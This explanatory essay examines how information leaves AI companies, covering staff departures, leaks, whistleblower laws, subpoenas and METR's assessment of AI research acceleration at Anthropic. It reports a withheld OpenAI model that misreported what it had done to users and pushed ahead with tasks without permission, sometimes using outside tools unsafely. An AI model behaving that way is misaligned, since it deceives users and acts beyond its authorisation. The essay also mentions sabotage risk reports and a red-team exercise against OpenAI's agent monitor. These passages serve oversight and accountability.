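Companies still publish many papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 1,425 papers from 163 industry institutions and 4,851 from 611 academic ones. Google and Microsoft were the two institutions with the most papers. A fall in companies' share of papers does not show that they have become more secretive, since their share would also fall if universities published more. Measuring secrecy would require knowing how many studies companies completed but did not publish.

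Staff occasionally reveal some of this. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. The company said it had expanded the team's work. Both accounts could be accurate, because a team can grow and publish more while dropping the papers its employer likes least. The complaint resembles Sattizahn and Savage's about Meta, but it came with much less evidence.

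### Where the comparison with Facebook fails

AI developers publish much more about their products' faults than Facebook did before 2021. Anthropic releases a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months. The first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR, whereas Facebook's research on teenage girls had no outside reviewer.

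OpenAI explained within days that it had overruled its own testers' doubts about the flattering model, whereas the public learned about Project Daisy's results and the reluctance to launch it from Haugen's documents. But ChatGPT's users had already noticed the flattery, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Its openness is therefore weak evidence that it would disclose a problem only its staff could see.

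Published reports also leave things out. OpenAI describes its safety tests in system cards for big launches, but it treated its April 2025 update as minor and did not announce it prominently. Anthropic redacted parts of its April 2026 risk report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company let technical staff and some outside reviewers see the missing text and asked reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This review is better than letting the company decide alone, but other readers have to trust people the company chose.

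In one respect, chatbots are harder for outsiders to study than Facebook, where they could at least collect public posts. Almost nothing people type to a chatbot is public, and the most informative conversations, those about suicide or delusions, are also the ones users would least want a stranger to read. A developer could avoid much of this problem by running outside researchers' analyses on its own servers and releasing only totals, provided the researchers could check the code and examine a sample of errors with personal details removed. At OpenAI, researchers could begin by measuring the share of suicidal conversations in which ChatGPT still gives a bad answer.

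## How inside knowledge gets out of AI companies

Only an AI developer knows how a model behaved before release or how quickly its next model is improving. The public may learn this from an employee, a newspaper, a court or an outside evaluator. One of the most detailed accounts so far came from the research group METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

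### Staff who speak out

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred anyone who signed it from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms within weeks and released former staff from them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.

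In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

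More recent critics have mostly written articles. In October 2025 Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* that the company should prove it had reduced the mental health risks of ChatGPT before allowing erotica. He complained that OpenAI had released new figures on users in distress without earlier ones for comparison. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in the same newspaper that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes.

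Neither article came with internal documents like Haugen's, so readers learned what worried a well-informed person but could not check what that person had seen. They could check Adler's complaint about the figures, however, because one set of estimates does not show a trend.

### Two stories in the press

Jeff Horwitz, one of the *Journal* reporters behind the Facebook Files, later moved to Reuters. In August 2025 he reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out how its chatbots should behave. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said these passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked.

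Outsiders posing as children could have found that Meta's chatbots flirted with them, but they could not have known whether this was a malfunction or permitted behaviour. The document showed that Meta permitted it, but not how many children had such conversations, which could be learned only from Meta's logs.

The second story was only partly a leak. In September 2026 the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less reliably honest than its predecessor with users about what it had or had not done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision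 later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Jain described the results in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. They also can't test the model, because OpenAI never released it. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Jain as saying the company has "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. This suggests the bar for internal use is lower, and it leaves open whether staff kept using the model. A model that exceeds its instructions could also do damage inside the company.

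The story made OpenAI look careful, so it is little evidence of whether the public would hear about a model that failed the same tests and went on sale anyway.

### Whom the law protects

Three measures deal specifically with AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill before the US Congress.

| Measure | Who is covered | For disclosing what | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
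|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, regulators such as the EU's AI Office, or in some cases the public | Reporting channel open since November 2025; protection since August 2026 |
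| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company who can act on it | Not passed |

SB 53 is the narrowest. It defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report such risks internally.

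Suppose a data scientist at OpenAI finds that ChatGPT is making lonely teenagers lonelier. SB 53 would probably not protect her, because the harm would not come from a single incident and her job may not involve safety incidents. EU law would help only if OpenAI had broken the AI Act. The federal bill might protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health. Someone who disclosed surveys of teenagers like those Haugen copied would face much the same problem.

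None of the three measures gives an employee a general right to go to the press. EU law protects public disclosure mainly where the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The American measures do not list the press among the protected recipients, so an employee who gave a reporter the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra could not rely on those measures for protection.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would let employees who faced retaliation complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. Under the bill, an agreement not to criticise the company could not stop a former employee from going to a regulator,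 which would deal with part of the problem at OpenAI in 2024.

But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A court might have to decide whether that includes copying thousands of confidential pages, as Haugen did, or only describing what is in them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that one representative from each party would lead a House version. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have urged the responsible committee to support the bill. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed it still in that committee in June 2026, with no action recorded since its introduction. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January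 2027.

### What companies can be made to hand over

Regulators and courts can demand internal documents without waiting for a whistleblower. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It normally has to keep such material confidential, so the public may see it only if the agency sues or publishes its findings.

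Lawsuits can force AI companies to hand over users' conversations. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles without permission, and in late 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. That is 20 times as many as researchers collected for WildChat, and the users had not agreed to share them, so they probably wrote more candidly. At OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal messages, the sample would contain about 10,000 of them even if each conversation had only one message. But the publishers' lawyers and experts can use the data only for the lawsuit, which is about copyright. OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds, and the users had no say in it.

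Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first US state to require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. This is an advantage over any voluntary arrangement because a company can't postpone an audit on account of a bad year. But the audits will reveal little if, like the one in Meta's settlement, they check only whether a company kept its promises.

### METR at Anthropic

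AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI. If this greatly speeds up their progress, governments and safety researchers will have less time to respond to each new model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect from inside the company.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. It held about 15 interviews and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, along with internal data on training, computing power, headcount, staff use of AI and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

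METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast, and its team was not unanimous, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

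The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models.

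*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Scores from Anthropic's more recent internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely, and they helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders could not have obtained these scores by testing released products.

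METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI's share is much less certain than the overall estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

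In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere. If an employee had leaked only the poll results, newspapers might well have reported that AI was making Anthropic's research 12 times faster.

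### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR listed the information it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redaction is a serious loss because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same figures. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

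Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings would have embarrassed the company.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need the company's money. But it still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

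### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

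The public statement was accurate if 1.97 was right, but it was misleading in much the same way as Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, because readers would have imagined a number comfortably below two. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI is speeding up research enough to call for extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on those it already had.

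An earlier review had found more basic problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with the February risk report that the danger from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no", which an outsider could not have spotted from the published summary alone. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

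The terms of access vary by project. METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its November assessment. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release that September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

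### How the channels compare

| Channel | How soon the public heard | Who chose what to reveal | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI staff | When they chose to speak | The writer | Little about events inside |
| Meta's chatbot rules | After Meta had approved them | Reuters and its source | Meta confirmed the document; anyone could test the chatbots |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before the planned launch | Partly OpenAI | Almost nothing |
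| ChatGPT logs | Not public; ordered about two years after the first suit | The court | Experts in the lawsuit can analyse them |
| METR at Anthropic | A week after the work ended | METR, subject to Anthropic's refusals and redactions | Some of the analysis of test scores |

METR's assessment gives the most complete picture of these, because the team could ask follow-up questions and look for evidence against its own conclusions. Readers of a leaked forecast would have had to guess what the numbers meant. METR also worked quickly, whereas lawsuits usually reveal what a company was doing years earlier.

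The weakness of METR's inquiry at Anthropic is that it needed the company's invitation. Anthropic agreed to an inquiry into a trend that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning about in public. The inquiry provides no evidence about developers that refuse one, and a company that was hiding something would be unlikely to agree. An employee or a regulator can act without the company's consent, so even a good system of invited evaluators would not replace whistleblowers and subpoenas.

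### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says it removed information that could help other developers speed up. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on both grounds. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one decided a particular case.

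Some of the material is probably sensitive. An account of which obstacles Anthropic had met, and how it expected to get past them, could save a competitor months. A single figure for how fast its algorithms were improving would be less sensitive, because rivals would learn from it that progress was possible but not how to achieve it.

Security is another concern, because every outside organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's own computers, much as the EU's rules for vetted researchers allow.

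Neither argument explains why only one outside group should see the evidence. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. A parliamentary committee may be poorly suited to keeping trade secrets, but White did not offer to show the material instead to the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models.

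Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if the alternative was no report at all, but he backed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let members read the evidence in private. Anthropic could also publish some of the evidence after a year or so, when rivals would gain less from it, though the warning would also have lost much of its value by then.

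Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A second team of evaluators could then check METR's interpretation of the ambiguous evidence without exposing that evidence to competitors. For the public to benefit, both teams would need the right to disclose where they disagreed.
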